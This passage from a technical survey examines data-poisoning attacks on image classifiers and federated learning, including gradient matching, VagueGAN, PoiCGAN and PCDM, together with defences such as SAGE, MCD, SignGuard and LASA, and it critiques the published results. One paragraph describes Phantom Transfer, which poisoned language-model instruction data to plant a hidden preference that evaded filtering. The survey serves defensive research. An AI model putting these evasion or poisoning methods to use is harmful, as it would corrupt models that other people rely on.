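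Some images used in clean-label attacks were visibly altered. With the original settings, feature collision made the cat in one image unrecognisable. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that in many situations, getting past automated checks may matter more than looking natural.

### Matching a gradient

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that did much better in the standard test, at 26%. The simplest way to make a model misclassify a picture is to put that picture in the training set with the wrong label, but a reviewer would spot it. Training responds only to the gradient, so the attacker can instead look for correctly labelled pictures that produce a similar gradient.

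Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on the target picture with the false label, and $L$ the ordinary training loss. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the attacker's loss by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\cos(\nabla L_{\text{adv}}, \nabla L)$$

The attacker changes the pixels of the poisoned images, within a strict limit, to raise the cosine between their combined gradient and the gradient of the mislabelled target. If the cosine is positive, each small enough step that reduces the training loss also reduces the attacker's loss. The attacker matches only the direction of the gradients because their lengths vary enormously during training.

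The attacker does this on one trained network, but the victim trains a new one from random starting values, so the match may not last. It did last in a test with ResNet-18, where the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with feature collision by training ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. Preparing the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Augmentation cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose back to 91% when the attacker applied random crops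 and flips while preparing the images.

Filters that look for outliers in feature space did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images were spread out like the clean ones. Adding noise to the gradients during training, as developers do to protect privacy, helped, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

This attack keeps the original labels and changes the pixels to copy the gradient direction that a false label would produce. Geiping and colleagues note that if the pixel changes were unlimited, the best poisoned image would be the target itself with a false label. Against a defender who inspects gradients, the attack's only advantage over a mass label flip is that it imitates one mislabelled picture instead of a whole class.

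### Gradient matching in federated learning

Yang, Zheng and colleagues applied gradient matching to federated learning on connected devices in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* (2022). They used ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious, and the server picked five clients at random each round. The malicious client waited until the model had almost converged, around round 80 of 100. By then, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so they are less likely to undo the attack.

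The attack adds a second goal to the gradient matching. While the malicious client trains, it also minimises the distance between its own model and the global one:

$$\alpha\,(1 - \cos) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{distance to the global model}$$

A client whose model stays close to the global one sends a short update, which would help the attacker stay under a limit on update length. But the attacker has to change the training program to add the distance term, so this is partly model poisoning.

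Yang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on all ten target images they tried. Poisoning 1% of the client's data was enough, but took 800 rounds instead of the 100 needed when the client poisoned all of it. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% from 95%.

Their evidence for stealth is weaker. They report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher the less an image has changed, of more than 60 decibels. That would mean a typical change of a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, which rounding would mostly erase, yet the attack allowed changes of up to 16 levels. Other figures in the same paper show much less similarity. They also say that the attack gets past Krum and related rules, but their numbers for this repeat those of a different experiment under headings that don't fit. The claim could still be true, since they used ResNet-18, and Multi-Krum had also been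 poor at detecting label flips with that model.

Yang and colleagues keep the original labels because people or a trained classifier could spot false ones. But Bhagoji and colleagues had already noted that nobody inspects a client's samples, so the attacker could add the target picture with a false label and get the desired gradient directly.

### Cleaning with a few confirmed examples

A recent defence for collections that someone can inspect starts from a few images that experts have checked thoroughly. Many older defences also need a verified set, but they assume that everything in it is clean. Zeng and colleagues found that one detector caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when it had 100 clean examples to compare with, but only 3% when even one of those 100 was poisoned.

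*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmed poisoned images as well as clean ones. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. These are far too few to train a classifier, so the researchers train only a feature extractor, using a separate collection, CIFAR-100. In each training step, the extractor predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others, which teaches it to place similar images close together.

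The defence then freezes the extractor and computes the cosine similarity $s_j$ between each unchecked image and every verified image $j$. With $g_j = 1$ for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones, the image's score is

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

and the defence removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The number $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. Suppose an image is equally similar to all 20 clean examples and equally similar to both poisoned ones. The two poisoned examples then need ten times the weight each, so their similarity has to be higher by $\ln(10)/\tau$. Han and colleagues list two values of $\tau$ for what appears to be the same extractor. The margin would be 0.18 with one and 0.65 with the other.

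They tested three attacks that target a single image: feature collision, gradient matching, and bullseye polytope, a successor to feature collision that surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. The table gives averages for pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
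|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 497 | 272 |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% | 496 | 336 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 480 | 417 |

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found 96% to 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 0.5% to 1% of the clean ones across all the pixel limits Han and colleagues tried. They report a "false positive" rate of 35% to 51%, but that is the share of removed images that were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poisoned images, though the success rate of bullseye polytope still fell from 30% to 10%.

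The removal counts are better evidence than the success rates. Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching images in the same test, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. A few of the poisoned images might account for most of the attack's effect. But the model's accuracy also fell by almost 5 points, and removing 225 images out of 50,000 shouldn't lower it that much. The other defences showed similar drops, which suggests that something else about the training had changed too.

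Backdoors were harder to stop. Han and colleagues tested four modern clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 1% of the training set. One, Narcissus, searches for a trigger that strongly suggests the chosen class, and SAGE reduced its success rate from 91% to 13%. The other three use fixed triggers but select which images to poison, and SAGE reduced their success rates from between 90% and 94% to between 27% and 46%. The early versions of these attacks now work poorly, but their successors work well against an undefended model and sometimes against a defended one.

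SAGE also depends on someone finding the first two poisoned images. If 1% of the collection is poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to check about 200 random images to find two. The annotators in the earlier study missed most altered pictures. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five poisoned examples to find most of the other poisoned images.

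The experiments didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two confirmed examples would be little help in finding the others, though each image would then be somewhat less effective as poison.

### Poisoned text without class labels

Inspection can fail even when the inspector knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned the examples that developers use to teach language models to follow instructions. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer and has no class label to check. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary prompts briefly. Then they deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed favourable to it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Draganov and colleagues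 tried 11 defences that work on the data, including a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked and another that paraphrased every answer, but none reliably stopped it. Even without any defence, the attack's strength varied between models. One model trained on data favouring Ronald Reagan named him as its favourite in 96% of answers, and another in only 6%. The main experiments poisoned the entire dataset, and the effect weakened as the share of poisoned examples fell. Questioning the trained models sometimes revealed an attack that checking the data had missed.

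## VagueGAN and PoiCGAN: generated samples with kept and with changed labels

An attacker can generate poisoned samples instead of editing real ones. Two attacks on federated learning do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real. This training pushes the generator towards samples that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones.

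*VagueGAN* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a GAN to make degraded samples of every class and keeps the original labels, with the goal of lowering the shared model's accuracy in general. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN to make pictures of one class that carry the label of another, so that the model mistakes one chosen class for another.

### A GAN that stops short

A standard GAN has the objective

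$$\min_G \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the sample that the generator makes from the random numbers $z$. If a certain kind of picture has density $p$ in the real data and $q$ in the generator's output, the best possible estimate is $D = p/(p+q)$. For a picture that is twice as common in the real data, that is 2/3. When the generator matches the real data exactly, $p = q$ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than 1/2.

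Perfect copies of real samples with correct labels would do no damage. VagueGAN therefore uses a suppression factor to weaken the competition between the two networks, which leaves the generated samples noisy. Adjusting the factor changes the amount of noise. Noisier samples can do more harm but look less like real data.

The evidence for this trade-off is more experimental than theoretical. Sun and colleagues' formula for the factor's effect can't hold for probability distributions, because each must add up to 1. A generator can't make every kind of picture rarer than it is in the real data, because if some kinds become rarer, others must become more common.

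### Why VagueGAN leaves the labels alone

The extended version by Sun and colleagues, *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024), defines the poisoned data by replacing each pair $(x, y)$ with $(x^p, y)$. Only the input changes, so VagueGAN is original-label poisoning. Whether it is also clean-label poisoning depends on how noisy the suppression factor leaves the images.

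VagueGAN keeps the original labels because flipping them changes how many samples of each class a client appears to have, which can show up as a statistical anomaly. This reason does not involve human inspectors.

The server never sees the labels, but it can partly infer their proportions. As shown earlier, the gradient for the bias of output neuron $i$ is $p_i - y_i$. Averaged over a client's samples, this equals the mean probability the model gives to class $i$ minus the share of samples labeled $i$.

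Suppose a client has ten pictures each of cats, dogs and birds, and an untrained model gives every class a probability of 1/3. The average bias gradients are all zero. If the client relabels its cats as dogs, the gradients become +0.33 for cat, −0.33 for dog and 0 for bird. If it instead replaces all its pictures with degraded ones and keeps the labels, the gradients stay at zero.

This protection is weaker later in training. For example, if the trained model classifies most noisy pictures as birds, the bird gradient becomes positive even though the client's labels are balanced. The protection is also unnecessary when honest clients have very different mixtures of classes.

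### What a degraded picture teaches the model

We can use the cat, dog and bird model again to compare degrading a picture with flipping its label. The clean cat has the feature vector (2, 0, 0). Suppose degrading the picture halves the cat feature and adds 2 to the third feature, which clean pictures never contain, so the vector becomes (1, 0, 2). The model then assigns a probability of 0.665 to cat, 0.245 to dog and 0.090 to bird.

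The table shows the output-weight gradient for each combination of picture and label. The last column gives the model's confidence that a clean cat is a cat after one training step of size 0.1 on that sample alone. Before the step, this confidence was 0.867.

| Picture | Label | Cosine with honest cat | Length | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | Cat | 1 | 0.36 | 0.880 |
| Clean cat | Dog | −0.99 | 2.47 | 0.739 |
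| Degraded cat | Cat | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.885 |
| Degraded cat | Dog | −0.44 | 2.26 | 0.814 |

When the degraded picture keeps its original label, the cosine is +0.44 instead of −0.44, so the sample would pass a test that rejects opposing directions. Its gradient is also less than half as long as that of either sample with a flipped label, but still 2.7 times as long as an honest sample's.

But here, training on the degraded picture makes the model slightly better at recognising clean cats, because the picture still contains some cat features and is still labelled "cat". Degrading it further doesn't help the attacker much. If the generator blurs cats and dogs until both have the features (1, 1, 0), the effects of training on those labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog" almost cancel out, and the model learns almost nothing from the client about telling cats and dogs apart.

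The damage from VagueGAN must therefore come mostly from things this small model leaves out. One candidate is the effect on the earlier layers, as with the outlier in the earlier calculation. Another is the loss of good data. A client that trains only on degraded pictures contributes less than an honest one, but its update still counts in the average.

Sun and colleagues report that VagueGAN reduced accuracy more than label flipping did and was harder to detect. The accuracy comparison is uneven because their label flippers changed the labels of only some classes, while VagueGAN replaced all of a malicious client's data. An attack that corrupts every class has more opportunity to lower overall accuracy than one that leaves several classes untouched, whatever it does to each sample. The result therefore shows that an attacker can do substantial harm without changing labels, but not that a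 degraded sample does more damage than a flipped one. The toy model suggests that the flipped sample does more.

### Too consistent

Some existing defences missed VagueGAN, but Sun and colleagues found a weakness in it themselves. Real photographs of cats differ in pose, lighting and background, while a generator can fool the discriminator with variations on a few successful pictures. A GAN's outputs therefore tend to resemble each other more than real samples do, which makes models trained on them unusually consistent.

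A little statistics shows why the samples' lack of variety carries over to the updates. Suppose each update averages the gradients of $n$ samples drawn at random, and the individual gradients have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around their mean. The average then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 samples, an honest client's updates vary by about 0.1. If the generated samples vary half as much, the malicious client's updates vary by 0.05. This low variation exposes the client even if no single update points in a strange direction or is too long.

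Sun and colleagues built Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) on this observation. MCD measures how widely each client's models are spread (its footprint) and treats a client with too small a footprint as a likely user of a GAN. This reverses the logic of Krum and is closer to that of FoolsGold, which also treats too much similarity as suspicious.

The published scores fit a rule that penalises only small footprints, but the formula printed in the paper differs from that rule. Anyone using MCD should probably check which one the software implements.

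Sun and colleagues report that MCD identified the poisoned data and models better than PCA or UMAP, a newer method for reducing data to a few dimensions. The title of the later journal version, *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, mentions the defence but omits the attack's name.

The main gap in the evidence is that the detection results lack false-alarm rates. A detector that flags every client finds all the attackers, so a detection rate means little by itself. Honest clients can also have updates that vary little. In the formula above, a client that averages 400 ordinary samples has updates that vary by 0.05, the same as the GAN user with 100. A fixed security camera pointed at a wall would also produce very similar samples.

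An attacker who knew about MCD could respond by mixing real pictures with the generated ones, which would restore some of the variety but dilute the poison. A generator with more varied outputs might avoid this dilution. PCDM, a later attack, uses a different kind of generator called a diffusion model, and its paper compares it directly with VagueGAN.

MCD shows why keeping the original labels isn't enough to hide poisoning. VagueGAN removed the anomaly in the label proportions, but its generated inputs created a new one because they vary less than real photographs. Ordinary label flipping doesn't have this problem, since it keeps the natural variety of the real photographs.

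### How PoiCGAN changes the labels

PoiCGAN does not keep the original labels. It uses a conditional GAN, in which the generator and the discriminator each receive a label as an extra input. Normally the discriminator checks whether a picture is real and fits its label, so a generator that receives the label "dog" learns to draw dogs.

Liu and colleagues corrupt this process. If the attacker wants the shared model to mistake cats for dogs, the discriminator trains on three kinds of pairs:

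- real cats with the label "dog", which it learns to accept as real
- real pictures of every other class with their correct labels, which it also learns to accept
- generated pictures with the label "dog", which it learns to reject

The generator always receives the label "dog", but it learns to draw cats because those pictures get accepted. The malicious client then trains on these pictures with the label "dog" and sends the resulting update to the server.

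The second kind of pair includes real dogs, which also carry the label "dog". The published procedure uses equal numbers of source pictures and other pictures. With six classes, and the other pictures sampled evenly from the five non-source classes, there would be one real dog for every five cats labelled "dog". A generator that matched this mixture would draw a dog about one time in six, and those samples would be correctly labelled. Liu and colleagues describe the generated pictures as resembling the source class, so this may be rare in practice.

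The published method also has a sign error. The generator is supposed to push $D$ towards 1, but the printed loss is $-\log(1-D)$, which is smallest when $D$ is 0. Minimising it would train the generator to make obvious fakes. But the generated pictures come to look like the source class during training, so the software presumably doesn't minimise the loss as printed.

The length of the GAN's training matters in much the same way as VagueGAN's suppression factor. With too little training, the pictures contain hardly any recognisable features of the source class, so the shared model doesn't learn to connect that class with the false label. Its accuracy on everything else also falls. If the GAN trains for too long, the pictures become almost identical to real ones, and Liu and colleagues say the method essentially turns into label flipping. The attack's success then declines again, which they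 attribute to a conflict with the honest clients.

The toy model supports part of this explanation, because a degraded cat image labelled "dog" conflicts less with correctly labelled cats than a clean one does. But the degraded image does less than half as much damage in a single step, so the toy model explains the lower visibility better than the higher success rate.

### Results without a defence

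Liu and colleagues tested the attack on industrial images of steel surface defects, power line faults, and textures of materials such as wood and fabric. The server picked ten of the 20 clients in each round. In the main tests, 40% of the clients were malicious, which is a large share for a real system.

Across the three datasets, the shared model misclassified an average of 83.97% of source pictures as the target class. The lead over other attacks was between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points, though the abstract gives 83.97% as the improvement. The other attacks were Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping, Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating attack, and ADA, which uses last-layer gradients to choose a target class that is easy to reach.

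Overall accuracy under PoiCGAN averaged 85.13%, 8.87 points below the unattacked models. Under the other attacks it fell by more than 20 points. PoiCGAN's loss is small largely because the attack aims to cause errors in only one class. The steel pictures have six equally common classes, so misclassifying every picture in the source class would lower overall accuracy by at most 17 points. But this doesn't explain why the targeted label flipping lowered accuracy so much more, because it could also have been limited to one class.

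### The tests that PoiCGAN passed

To measure concealment, Liu and colleagues used PCA to reduce every client's model to a point in two dimensions. Their score is one divided by the distance between the centre of the honest clients' points and the centre of the malicious clients' points, so a higher score means a stealthier attack. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of distance for VagueGAN.

On the power-line pictures, PoiCGAN scored 375 and the other attacks scored 58 to 67, so PoiCGAN's malicious models were about six times closer to the honest ones.

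This score ignores how spread out the points are, which is a serious limitation. If two groups have centres 1 apart and each group is only 0.1 wide, any clustering method can separate them. If the centres are 5 apart and each group is 10 wide, the groups overlap heavily. Yet by this score, the first attack is five times stealthier. The omission matters especially for an attack built on a GAN, because its models may be unusually consistent.

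The score also covers the whole model. In the earlier ResNet-18 comparison, a label flip was practically invisible across the whole model but obvious at the two affected neurons. Liu and colleagues also used ResNet-18 for the power-line pictures, so a high score doesn't rule out a large change in the output layer.

They also tested the attacks against three defences: FLAME, RLR and Krum. FLAME clusters the updates, limits their influence and adds noise. RLR adjusts the server's learning rate according to the direction and size of the clients' updates. The table shows the share of source pictures that the shared model misclassified as the target class.

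| Pictures and defence | Label flipping | Alternating attack | ADA | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines, FLAME | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| Steel, RLR | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Textures, Krum | 15% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

PoiCGAN did best in every row, by a wide margin in two of them. This is evidence that an attack with false labels can get past general defences. However, there were very few test pictures, so the percentages are not precise enough to justify their decimal places. The power-line percentages correspond to 2, 3, 2 and 13 pictures out of 23. PoiCGAN's result there is uncertain by about 20 points either way, but it is still clearly better than the other three.

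In that test, PoiCGAN caused 11 more of these errors than label flipping did. Among 146 test pictures, that should make accuracy 7.5 points lower than with label flipping, but it was only 2.4 points lower. The model may already have been getting some of those pictures wrong in other ways.

PoiCGAN was less stealthy on steel. Accuracy under RLR was 77.3%, compared with 94.4% for the unattacked model and 82% to 88% under the other attacks. A server with a few labelled test pictures would have detected the drop.

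The Krum test also fell outside Krum's guarantee, which Blanchard and colleagues proved for $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ the number of malicious ones. With ten updates and four attackers, both sides equal 10. Krum then scores each update by its distance to its four nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, three of those neighbours can be the other attackers' updates. If the malicious updates are very similar, only one honest update has to be reasonably close for a malicious one to score well. Each defence was also tested on only one dataset, so the table can't show which defence works best.

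### Do stealthy attacks need original labels?

PoiCGAN shows that an attacker does not always have to keep the original labels to avoid detection. False labels can pass tests that measure distance over a whole model. Earlier results for plain label flipping had already suggested this, since Multi-Krum was poor at finding flips in large networks.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the narrower claim that original labels help against detectors that look for the effects of false labels. They used no detector that examines the two affected output neurons, as LFighter does, and there are good reasons to think such a detector would find something.

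The generator always receives the target label, and the malicious clients trained only on generated pictures, so every sample on such a client has the same label. In the earlier example with thirty pictures and an untrained model, the average bias gradients would be +0.33 for cat, −0.67 for dog and +0.33 for bird. This distorts the label proportions more than ordinary flipping does, whereas VagueGAN avoids such an anomaly. The distortion should be easy to see unless some honest clients also have only dog pictures.

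Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why their attack stays hidden. They say the malicious model learns the poisoned samples much as it would learn clean data from the target class. That makes sense where many clients hold mostly target-class data, but much less where few do.

PoiCGAN also doesn't test its attack against MCD. Its samples come from a generator, as VagueGAN's do, so the same lack of variety could expose the attack, and changing the labels does not prevent this.

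People who could see the data would find PoiCGAN's poisoned samples easier to spot. Liu and colleagues say that even experienced observers would struggle to tell the generated images from real ones, but only "without access to label information". With the labels, an inspector would see one kind of steel defect labeled as another.

These results don't show which attack is stealthier, because the two have different goals. An attacker who wants a model to classify cats as dogs has to raise the dog score and lower the cat score for pictures with cat features, and flipping the labels does that directly. With the original labels, the attacker has to alter the inputs to imitate the gradient that flipped labels would produce, as the clean-label attacks on image collections do. An attacker who only wants a worse model doesn't need the updates to point in any particular direction, so keeping the labels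 is less of a disadvantage. VagueGAN can spread its damage over every class, but a server that monitors overall accuracy is then more likely to detect it than an equally successful attack on one class.

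## PCDM: poisoned samples from a diffusion model

MCD could detect VagueGAN's samples because they were too much alike. In May 2026, the same group published an attack that replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a type of generator whose outputs vary more. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PCDM* that the new attack does more damage than VagueGAN and largely evades the eleven defences they tried, including MCD. Like VagueGAN, it keeps the original labels and is meant to make the shared model worse in general.

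### How the generator works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it mixes a real picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps, so the first mixtures are slightly grainy and the last is almost pure noise. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, for example, the mixture contains 0.8 times the picture and 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, adding some fresh randomness along the way, so two runs rarely end with the same picture.

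PCDM changes this process in two ways. First, it adds a "poisoning vector" of random numbers to the data the network processes. The vector's mean shifts all the generated pictures in the same way, and its standard deviation makes them vary more. Second, PCDM takes far fewer, larger steps than a standard diffusion model. The network then removes the noise less precisely, and some of it stays in the picture.

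Taking fewer steps also saves time. Training the generator and making 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 for a standard diffusion model and 189 for VagueGAN. Sun and colleagues have small wireless devices in mind, but they measured these times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Each generated picture takes the label of one of the malicious client's original samples, and the client then trains only on generated pictures. Its label proportions therefore stay the same, as with VagueGAN. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept the labels.

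In PCDM's theory, the poisoning vector leaves the noise-adding half of the diffusion process unchanged. The printed training formula contradicts this, because it adds the vector to the picture before mixing in the noise. A network trained with that formula would simply learn to reproduce shifted pictures.

### The attacker's problem

Sun and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

$$\max\ a_r - \hat a_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_j < S \ \text{ for every malicious client } j$$

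where $a_r$ is the shared model's accuracy in round $r$ without the attack and $\hat a_r$ its accuracy with it. To get $s_j$, the server reduces every client's models from several rounds to a few dimensions, then averages the distance between client $j$'s models and everyone else's. It rejects clients whose average exceeds the threshold $S$. Frederickson and colleagues' penalty formula also weighed damage against distance, but it measured the distance between inputs.

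A server can set $S$ at the median of the clients' scores. About half of the scores then exceed it even when all clients are honest, so an attacker would have to look more typical than half of the honest clients to stay below it.

PCDM doesn't solve this problem directly. The generator trains only to estimate noise, and its loss includes neither the shared model's accuracy nor $s_j$. Sun and colleagues assume that the attackers can't see the honest clients' models, so the attackers couldn't calculate $s_j$ anyway. The researchers, who could see those models, used the distances to recommend settings for the generator. A real attacker would have to rely on those settings or guess.

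### How much damage it does

The main experiments ran for 200 rounds with 100 clients, and the server picked 20 of them at random in each round. The table shows the shared model's accuracy under plain averaging when 30% of the clients were malicious. The non-IID data came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5.

| Data | No attack | Label flipping | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 88.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
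| CIFAR-10, IID | 76.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 73.6% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 55.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 53.4% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

PCDM did slightly more damage than VagueGAN in most of these tests. On CIFAR-100, however, Sun and colleagues tested four proportions of malicious clients with each kind of data, and VagueGAN did more damage in four of the eight cases.

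The comparison with label flipping is uneven, as it was for VagueGAN. The label-flipping figures match, to rounding, those in Sun and colleagues' earlier VagueGAN paper, where the CIFAR-10 attackers relabelled only one of the ten classes. With 30% malicious clients and IID data, that corrupts about 3% of all training samples, whereas PCDM replaces all of the malicious clients' data, which is 30% of the total. On CIFAR-10, PCDM lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, while label flipping lowered it by 3.4 points with about a tenth as much poisoned data.

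The results for all the older attacks and for the unattacked models are the same in both papers, which is odd because the earlier paper describes a different setup, with 60 clients and 10 taking part in each round. Either the group reused its old results or one of the descriptions is wrong, so PCDM's lead of 0.2 points over VagueGAN on CIFAR-10 means very little.

Part of PCDM's 18-point accuracy drop on CIFAR-100 may also come from a lack of training data rather than from the poisoning vector. When Sun and colleagues replaced PCDM with a standard diffusion model, accuracy still fell. They attribute this to the clients having too little data to train a good generator. With 50,000 training pictures spread over 100 clients and 100 classes, each client has about five pictures per class.

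### What the detectors measure

Sun and colleagues tested eight detectors on Fashion-MNIST. They differ in what they treat as suspicious.

| What it measures | Detectors | Suspicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | PCA, UMAP, K-means, FedDMC | Far from the main group, or in a separate cluster |
| Direction | CONTRA, DnC | Updates that point in an unusual direction |
| Density | LoMar | Updates distributed differently from their neighbours |
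| Consistency | MCD | Models with an unusual centre or too little variation over many rounds |

In the reported tests, the detectors did well against label flipping, moderately well against noise added to real pictures, and badly against generated samples. MCD was the best detector against noise and GANs, but it did not detect PCDM effectively.

Two-dimensional plots of the models suggest why. The label flippers' models lie apart from the honest clients' models. VagueGAN's models lie among the honest ones but cover a much smaller area, or footprint, while PCDM's are spread about as widely as the honest ones. The VagueGAN paper reports footprints of 0.9 to 1.4 for the four GAN users and 3.3 to 8.3 for the honest clients. If PCDM gives the malicious clients a normal footprint, it removes the difference that MCD relied on.

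However, the plots can't show that the models are indistinguishable, because PCA may drop the directions in which they differ. Sun and colleagues also list the quantity each defence measures and call this a quantitative validation, but the list contains no measurements of the poisoned updates.

The way they score the detectors makes weak ones look better than they are. The score is

$$100 \times \big(0.6 \times \text{share of attackers found} + 0.4 \times \text{share of honest clients kept}\big)$$

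A detector that flags every client scores 60, and one that flags none scores 40. One that flags clients at random scores between those, so a detector that scores 55 might have learned nothing.

The PCDM paper's version of CONTRA also seems to work the wrong way round. The paper describes it as flagging clients whose updates point in a different direction from the others, but the original CONTRA, like FoolsGold, penalises clients whose updates are too similar. If the software follows the paper's description, the experiment didn't test whether malicious clients using the same kind of generator produce similar updates.

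Fashion-MNIST is also a fairly easy dataset. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that around 30% of the defence studies they reviewed used only MNIST, which resists poisoning even without a defence and can make a defence look better than it is. An easy dataset creates a different problem when testing an attack's stealth. PCDM caused a loss of only 3.8 points on Fashion-MNIST, so evading detection there doesn't show that it could evade detection while causing the much larger losses seen on CIFAR-100.

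### SignGuard counts signs

Sun and colleagues also tried the robust aggregation rules Multi-Krum, SignGuard and LASA. SignGuard was designed to counter attackers who write their own updates and keep them close to those of honest clients.

One such attack, Little is Enough, starts from the average honest update and shifts every entry by a fraction of its standard deviation. Suppose the honest updates for one parameter average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Shifting the average down by 0.4 standard deviations gives −0.1, an unremarkable value that pushes the parameter the wrong way. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* that the resulting update can be closer to the honest average than some honest updates are, and have a higher cosine similarity with it. Tests of distance and direction can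 therefore both miss it.

But the shift also changes the number of positive and negative entries, which SignGuard checks. It first discards updates that are much longer or shorter than the median. It then takes a random tenth of the parameters, counts the positive, negative and zero entries in each update, groups clients with similar counts, and keeps the largest group. Finally, it averages the updates that passed both checks, shortening any longer than the median.

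In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, the Little is Enough attack reduced accuracy to 42.6% under Multi-Krum. Under SignGuard, accuracy stayed at 92.9%, close to the 93.2% of an unattacked model.

Counting signs can miss an attack that reverses every sign in an update. ResNet-18's updates have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative entries, so the reversal hardly changes the counts. Under this attack, SignGuard accepted 39% of the malicious updates and rejected 31% of the honest ones. A version that also used cosine similarity accepted only 10% of the malicious updates.

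### LASA checks each layer

LASA, introduced by Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, checks each layer of the network separately. It first sets the smallest 30% of the entries in each client's update to zero. For every layer, it then calculates the length of each client's update and the share of its nonzero entries that are positive. If either value is too far from the median, LASA leaves that client's layer out of the average but can still use the client's other layers.

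They tested the two checks separately on handwriting data split by writer. In the noise attack, the malicious clients added large random numbers to their updates. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious clients kept their updates no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates were from each other.

| Check | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under Min-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 84.3% | 40.5% |
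| Signs only | 68.4% | 84.3% |
| LASA | 84.1% | 84.2% |

The length check stopped the long updates and the sign check stopped the carefully placed ones, so the server needed both.

Checking each layer separately should help against label flipping too, because the output layer is no longer outnumbered by millions of other parameters, but the sign check can still miss a flipped label. It measures the share of positive entries, which doesn't show which neurons they belong to. In the cat, dog and bird model, flipping a cat's label to "dog" swaps the signs at the cat and dog neurons, but the gradient still has one negative entry and two positive ones, so the check gives the same result. Keeping the original label therefore gives an attacker no advantage against this check, although the flipped sample's longer gradient might still reveal it.

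### Does PCDM defeat every defence?

For the robust aggregation tests, Sun and colleagues switched to ResNet-18, which is why the accuracies without an attack are higher than before.

| Aggregation | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.25% | 84.73% | 65.99% | 55.26% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.51% | 82.79% | 52.66% | 50.68% |
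| SignGuard | 89.90% | 85.32% | 63.64% | 56.83% |
| LASA | 91.95% | 85.84% | 63.96% | 61.15% |

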